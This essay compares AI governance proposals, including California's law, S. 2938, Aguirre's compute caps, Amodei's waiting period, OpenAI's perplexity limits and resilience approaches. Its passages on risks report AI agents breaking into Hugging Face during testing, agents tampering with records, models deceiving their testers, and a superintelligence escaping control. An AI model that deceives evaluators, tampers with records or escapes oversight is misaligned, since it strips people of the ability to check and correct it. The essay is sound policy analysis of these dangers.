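An unreleased model can attack outside computers or help a company's leaders gain power, so a law that takes effect at release can come too late. California covers part of this danger by requiring companies to submit regular summaries of risks from internal use and to have frameworks that deal with models getting around oversight. But the summaries are confidential, and companies don't need the state's approval to use a model internally. S. 2938 would ban only the deployment of untested models, and it defines deployment as making a system available outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore keep using an untested model itself, although the bill would give the department access to information about it.

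No one can control an open-weight model after its release. Scannell told MLex that a market restriction may not matter if a model stays available online, and the June order would have been useless against a model that people had already downloaded. S. 2938 would help most with open-weight models because it counts open publication as deployment, so the government would see the model before it was published. But the bill would be effective only if it let the government stop publication after a bad result and if other countries had similar rules.

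### Fines after the harm

The penalties differ widely. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the EU's 3% comes to €600 million, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, less than a large developer could spend on a single experiment. S. 2938's minimum of $1 million a day is much better, because it would reach $365 million in a year and keep growing until the company complied.

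The civil penalties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to large developers, meaning those above the revenue threshold. A smaller company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must still publish a basic report and disclose serious incidents, but it would face no fine under either provision if it didn't. This may be sensible for a university spin-off, but much less so for a well-funded start-up with a frontier model and few customers.

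Even a very large fine is imposed only after the event. Like liability, it may deter a breach such as the one at Hugging Face, but it does much less to prevent a catastrophe that would cost more than any company could pay.

### Could targeted rules replace a ban?

Supporters of targeted rules can argue that a ban on superintelligence adds little, because the dangers of the next few years come from less capable models and the laws above already address some of those dangers. Other rules, such as DNA synthesis screening and security duties for hospitals and power companies, work whichever model is used. Regulators can change such rules as they learn, without first agreeing on what superintelligence is. Lagodinsky thinks the AI Act should be enough for frontier models, although recent hacking may require action before models are launched.

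The EU's code calls for companies to keep adding safeguards until every systemic risk, including loss of control, is acceptable. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, no company could honestly complete that process for one. Strict enforcement would therefore ban superintelligence until its risks were acceptable, and the same rule would apply to a weaker model that was just as dangerous.

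Strict enforcement can't be taken for granted, because the company itself decides what is acceptable and a more capable model may be better at deceiving the people who test it. The research exemption could also leave a superintelligence outside the AI Act while its developers were still training it, which may be when it is most dangerous. Targeted rules also depend on people being able to correct mistakes. The Commerce Department could stop Fable 5 because Anthropic's staff still controlled the servers and complied with the department's letter. If a superintelligence escaped, there might be nobody who could control it or carry out such an order.

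Targeted rules could replace a ban only if they applied from the start of training, included outside tests that a model couldn't easily fool, and let a regulator stop a project before anything went wrong. No existing law comes close to that. California's law would let a company train stronger and stronger models for years, as long as it published the required reports on time.

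## Proposals to stop or slow AI before superintelligence

The draft international agreement and the Sanders–Casar bill would each stop some AI development well short of superintelligence. Other proposals would also do so by limiting combinations of abilities, particular uses, or how fast the leading companies may develop AI.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, published *Keep the Future Human* in March 2025 as a statement of his own views. He argues that the worst dangers come from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. Such systems could replace people altogether. Neither AlphaFold, which excels at one task but takes no actions, nor a self-driving car, which acts on its own but only on roads, has all three properties.

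*Keep the Future Human* defines each property in its appendices, under *Compute accounting technical details*. A system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out long or complex real-world tasks without much supervision, or could easily be made to. It is strongly general if it does many things nobody specifically trained it for. It is strongly intelligent if it matches human experts, and a general system has to do so across a broad range of tasks.

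| Strong in | Needed before training | Needed before release |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | A safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees limited risk, and a kill switch nobody can remove |
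| Any, if above a compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

GPT-6 Astra would very probably count as strong in all three, since Aguirre puts OpenAI's much older o3 in the strong-intelligence group. OpenAI would then have needed permission to train Astra and a guarantee of limited risk to release it. Aguirre uses "guarantee" to mean a probability and a reason to believe it, like the failure rates engineers calculate in other safety-critical fields. No developer can offer that for a frontier model today, so the rule would in effect ban new systems of this kind until one could.

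The caps are 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 operations a second for running a system. The compute used for a larger model would also count toward the training total of any model distilled from it, which would close the gap New York's amendments opened.

Even so, the caps are looser than they look. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train, less than a tenth of what Aguirre would allow. If each copy of a model needs 10^13 operations a second, the cap on running AI would let 10 million copies work together as one system, thousands of times as many as used the message board in July.

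Aguirre intends the caps mainly as a backstop against runaway superintelligence. He accepts that a cap would have to be quite low to prevent weaker systems from doing serious damage, so preventing that damage depends mostly on the three-part test.

Because new regulation takes years, he would change liability law first. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, which would also be "joint and several": a victim could recover the full amount from any responsible company, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A company can lose no more than it owns, which limits how well ordinary liability deters it, and the threat of prison for its executives would partly fix this. Judges could also order a dangerous project to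 stop before it hurt anyone.

A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or that it used little compute. Aguirre would set the compute threshold at a tenth of the caps or lower, but at exactly a tenth, most of the 2026 Claude models could have qualified for the exemption on training compute. The threshold would have to be much lower to exclude them.

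The plan would help most against misaligned agents. It would also help considerably against cyberattacks, because the best hacking models are general agents. It would help less against biological risks, because a narrow virology model that takes no actions is strong in only one property, though Aguirre suggests in a footnote that such a model should probably face stricter rules. Preventing highly autonomous general systems would also leave a coup plotter without most of an AI workforce, if the government itself obeyed the rules.

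Gradual disempowerment would continue, but more slowly. Aguirre expects AI to replace far fewer jobs outright if nobody builds AGI, but still thinks "huge labor displacement" is probable over a period of years. He would respond with some form of universal income or assets, and with public ownership of shares in AI companies.

### Would it be harder to stop at human level?

Some people favor a pause but want to wait until AI reaches human level. They think AI won't be catastrophically dangerous before then, and that human-level systems could help with safety research. Dickens (2026) argues in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* that waiting would make a pause much harder to achieve. He counts an AI as human-level if it can do most jobs at least as well as skilled people.

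An AI that can do most jobs would be worth an enormous amount of money, so companies would lobby much harder against a pause than they do now.

Enforcement would also be harder. An AI that can speed up safety research can speed up capabilities research too, probably by more, because capabilities progress is easier to measure and AI tends to do best at measurable tasks. If one person with a good model could do work that now takes a team of PhDs, inspectors would have many more places to check.

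Dickens is also skeptical that a careful company should race ahead and then use its lead to work on safety at the last moment. Its managers would then face a certain loss if they stopped and only a possible disaster if they continued, and he doubts they could judge the risk rationally under so much pressure to continue. If human-level AI had already transformed the economy, a plan made beforehand might also no longer fit the circumstances.

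But he also says people already dislike AI and would dislike it far more if it took their jobs. He hopes unemployment will create enough political will to outweigh the money.

Job losses might build support for a pause, but people who lose their jobs may well ask for something other than a halt to AI training. A ban on replacing call center staff, or a tax on AI profits, would help them sooner. By the time job losses are widespread, workers may also have lost some of the bargaining power they would need to win a pause.

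The events of 2026 give some reason to think that stopping gets easier in at least one way as AI becomes more capable. OpenAI paused some of its training because very capable agents misbehaved, and nobody had persuaded it to do that when its models were weaker. But those pauses lasted days or weeks, which is much easier for a company than stopping for several years.

The argument for pausing now rather than later is convincing overall, mostly because of enforcement. But Dickens admits that by the time governments have the will and the rules for a pause, AI may have reached human level anyway, even if they pause "as soon as possible".

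### Red lines for uses and behavior

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which AI behaviors and uses to prohibit. They are very unlikely to meet that deadline. The call sets no limit on how intelligent AI may become. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state.

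The campaign leaves the exact lines to governments but gives examples. Some concern uses of AI, such as mass surveillance, lethal autonomous weapons, and letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Others concern the systems themselves, such as AI that copies or improves itself without permission, that people can't shut down, or that helps somebody make a weapon of mass destruction.

These lines would cover more of the five hazards than most of the other proposals. They address biological weapons and misaligned agents directly, and cyberattacks through a proposed ban on the uncontrolled release of hacking agents. The limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons would take away some of a dictator's most useful tools, but would not stop him from using AI for administrative work such as payroll. The lines would not cover gradual disempowerment at all, because a company can keep replacing clerks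 with AI without crossing any of them.

Proposed limits on AI are hard to turn into rules that a court can apply. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that a ban on "AI that could lead to extinction" is useless if only extinction can prove a violation. Nuclear controls instead use numerical thresholds, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. The essay calls for similar thresholds for dangerous AI abilities, such as autonomous replication, gathering resources at scale, and systematic deception. It warns that without these thresholds, companies will find legal ways around most of the ban, as multinationals do with taxes.

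That is good advice but harder to follow for AI than for plutonium, whose measured weight doesn't depend on who weighs it. How well a model does on a test depends on its tools, its budget and possibly whether it is trying to do well. A rule could still set a numerical limit, for example by allowing a model to copy itself to an outside computer in fewer than one in 1,000 trials. To be 95% confident that a model met this limit, a tester would need about 3,000 independent trials in which it never copied itself, which is feasible. It would be much harder to decide whether the July agents' tampering with records counted as "systematic deception".

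### Amodei's waiting period

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation to slow frontier AI development without stopping it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and AI's benefits are so great.

His most novel idea is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company that develops a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. He would also let the government block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would have to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees.

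Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and says it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Critics have estimated how much the waiting periods would delay superintelligence. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) both used forecasting models from the AI Futures Project, a research group that includes Lifland.

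| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI research fully automated (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days |
| AI able to do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for 60 days |

The delay to superintelligence is longer than a single wait because each new generation of models brings another. But it is shorter than the sum of the waits because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The estimates are very uncertain and not independent, but they are far shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped in September that pacing might provide. Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

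Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14-day delay, comparing the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. This seems a fair judgment of the delay. Lifland gives the experiment more credit as practice for longer waits, and it would be useful to know before a crisis whether a company can keep its best model away from its own researchers.

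Anthropic adopted a waiting period of 14 days, while its chief executive recommends 60 to 90. That gap also fits Dickens's worry about money. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and a commenter on Dickens's July post had already asked how an IPO would affect the chances of a pause. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. These are good reasons to require the waiting period by law.

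The waiting period wouldn't directly prevent any of the five hazards, because it limits how a company's researchers use a model, not how customers use it. The power to block a model is much more important, because it could stop one that helped with pathogens or hacking. It also covers training and internal use, so it could apply to agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. Evaluators inside a company might also notice a hidden loyalty or an executive with strange plans. But a president could use the power to block models against a company that refused an order, so the "well-defined administrative process" Amodei asks for is very important. The plan wouldn't stop the slow replacement of human workers.

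### OpenAI's limits and the perplexity measure

On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may surpass people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Unlike a ban, the plan would allow superintelligence in stages.

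They would measure progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to each possible next token, and perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a model gave the four tokens of a short phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Its perplexity is the fourth root of 2 × 4 × 8 × 4, which is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

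The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who published the company's scores a week earlier. Its main attraction is that it accounts for better training methods, which a compute limit misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considers it much better than compute alone for this reason. Kaplan, too, calls loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's figures in reply.

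But Kaplan argues that perplexity would make a poor basis for a limit. Developers measure it after the first stage of training, when a model has only learned to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes later and teaches the model to write code, solve scientific problems and behave as an assistant, so the score misses much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan adds that the measure is easy to manipulate. A developer near the limit would want its model to look worse and could, for example, leave out training data that resembled the test.

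His remaining objection is that a limit on perplexity would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. This could make misalignment worse, because that kind of training probably contributed to the July attack.

Kaplan works for OpenAI's closest rival, but his objections are strong. Pachocki did suggest using other measurements alongside loss. A limit based on perplexity might slow general progress toward superintelligence, but it would be nearly useless against biological weapons or cyberattacks, because two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in how well they hack.

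OpenAI's proposal also doesn't yet specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The first limit is supposed to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. If OpenAI applied that strictly, the limit could come well below superintelligence, and it would then address misaligned agents more than any other risk.

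### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject proposals to stop or slow AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did and about as slowly, because companies and institutions take decades to reorganize around a new technology. They would put most effort into resilience, making society better at preventing, absorbing and recovering from harm, whatever AI turns out to do.

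They mainly argue that a model can't be safe or dangerous by itself, and that protection therefore works best where the harm would happen. For example, when someone asks a model to write a persuasive email, the request usually doesn't show whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, but the recipient's email filter can check the links and the sender's address.

They also think that limits on development make society more fragile. As the knowledge needed to build capable models spreads and the cost falls, containing the technology would take increasingly harsh controls. If only a few approved companies could build strong models, each would become a single point of failure, and fewer outsiders could study the models or build defenses. When the controls eventually failed, a society that had relied on them would be unprepared.

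The evidence on cyberattacks and biology supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience well, because mechanical valves and DNA screening help against any model. Resilience would also help against a coup if it meant more independent courts, more suppliers of AI and more people able to refuse an order. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect many jobs to shift toward supervising AI, which would preserve some human influence if people really did supervise it.

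Their argument is weaker where a single failure could be catastrophic. Society can learn from a thousand phishing emails, but a pandemic could kill millions before anyone had improved the defenses. They also expect companies to keep AI out of important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing, before anyone had decided to trust them with anything.

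Replacing a water company's old equipment takes years, while open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking ability by only months. Slowing frontier AI development would leave more time for such resilience measures, so the two approaches complement each other more than their supporters tend to suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that governments might neglect the water companies if they could rely on a pause.

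### The benefits an earlier stop would give up

The strongest reason not to stop early is that AI might save a huge number of lives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 30 million more deaths, which is more people than most of the disasters in this debate would kill. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, the delay would have to lower the chance of human extinction by almost 0.4 percentage points to save as many lives on average. People who put the chance of extinction above 10% may find a reduction that large easy to believe, but it is more than the entire risk for anyone who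 puts the chance at one in 10,000.

The estimate probably exaggerates the harm of a pause. Drugs also need trials, factories and doctors, so a year without better models wouldn't delay every cure by a year. Aguirre notes that some of the most useful scientific systems are narrow. AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much compute as GPT-4, and his limits would not affect such tools. He accepts that some cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but argues that people could still get most of AI's benefits later, whereas a disaster might be permanent.

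People who are ill now can't wait for those later benefits, so a limit that allowed medical AI to continue would be much easier to justify than one that stopped everything. Such a limit would be hard to draw in biology, though.

### Models that people already have

A halt to new training would leave existing models in use. Aguirre warns that a capability is extremely difficult to roll back once it has spread, and he would rather prevent a dangerous system from being built than test it afterwards.

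This matters more for some hazards than others. In cybersecurity, a freeze would probably help defenders over time, because they could keep fixing flaws while the attackers' models stayed the same, though attackers would still get better at using those models and build better tools around them. In biology, DNA suppliers could improve their screening, but people could still get answers from the open models already on their computers. A government that wanted a loyal AI workforce could buy more copies of the models it already had.

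A freeze would do the least to prevent gradual disempowerment. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of the GPT-4 generation were enough to power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth". Aguirre uses this to argue that a halt would cost little. But if Webb is right, companies could also keep replacing people for 20 or 30 years without any new models.

A proposal's effect also depends on which developers have to stop. Slowing only frontier developers lets everyone else catch up, so an open-weight model could still match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability within months. Neither Anthropic's 14-day wait nor a perplexity limit set above Astra's level would prevent that. A worldwide halt that began now might prevent it, and this could be the halt's most valuable near-term effect.

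Aguirre does propose one way to control models after their release. AI chips could contain hardware that stops them after a set amount of computing unless the owner gets new permission. An authority could then switch off even an open-weight model by refusing to renew permission for the chips running it. The chips could also confirm their location. A signal travels at most 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a monitoring station within a millisecond must be less than 150 kilometers away.

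His example would require this permission only for clusters that can perform at least 10^18 operations a second, or about 1,000 H100s. If each copy of a model needs 10^13 operations a second, a cluster just under that size could run almost 100,000 copies. A lower threshold would cover more of these clusters, but it would also give somebody the power to switch off many ordinary computers. For a model that runs on a handful of chips, governments would still have to rely on laws against harmful uses and on defenses that work whichever model an attacker has.
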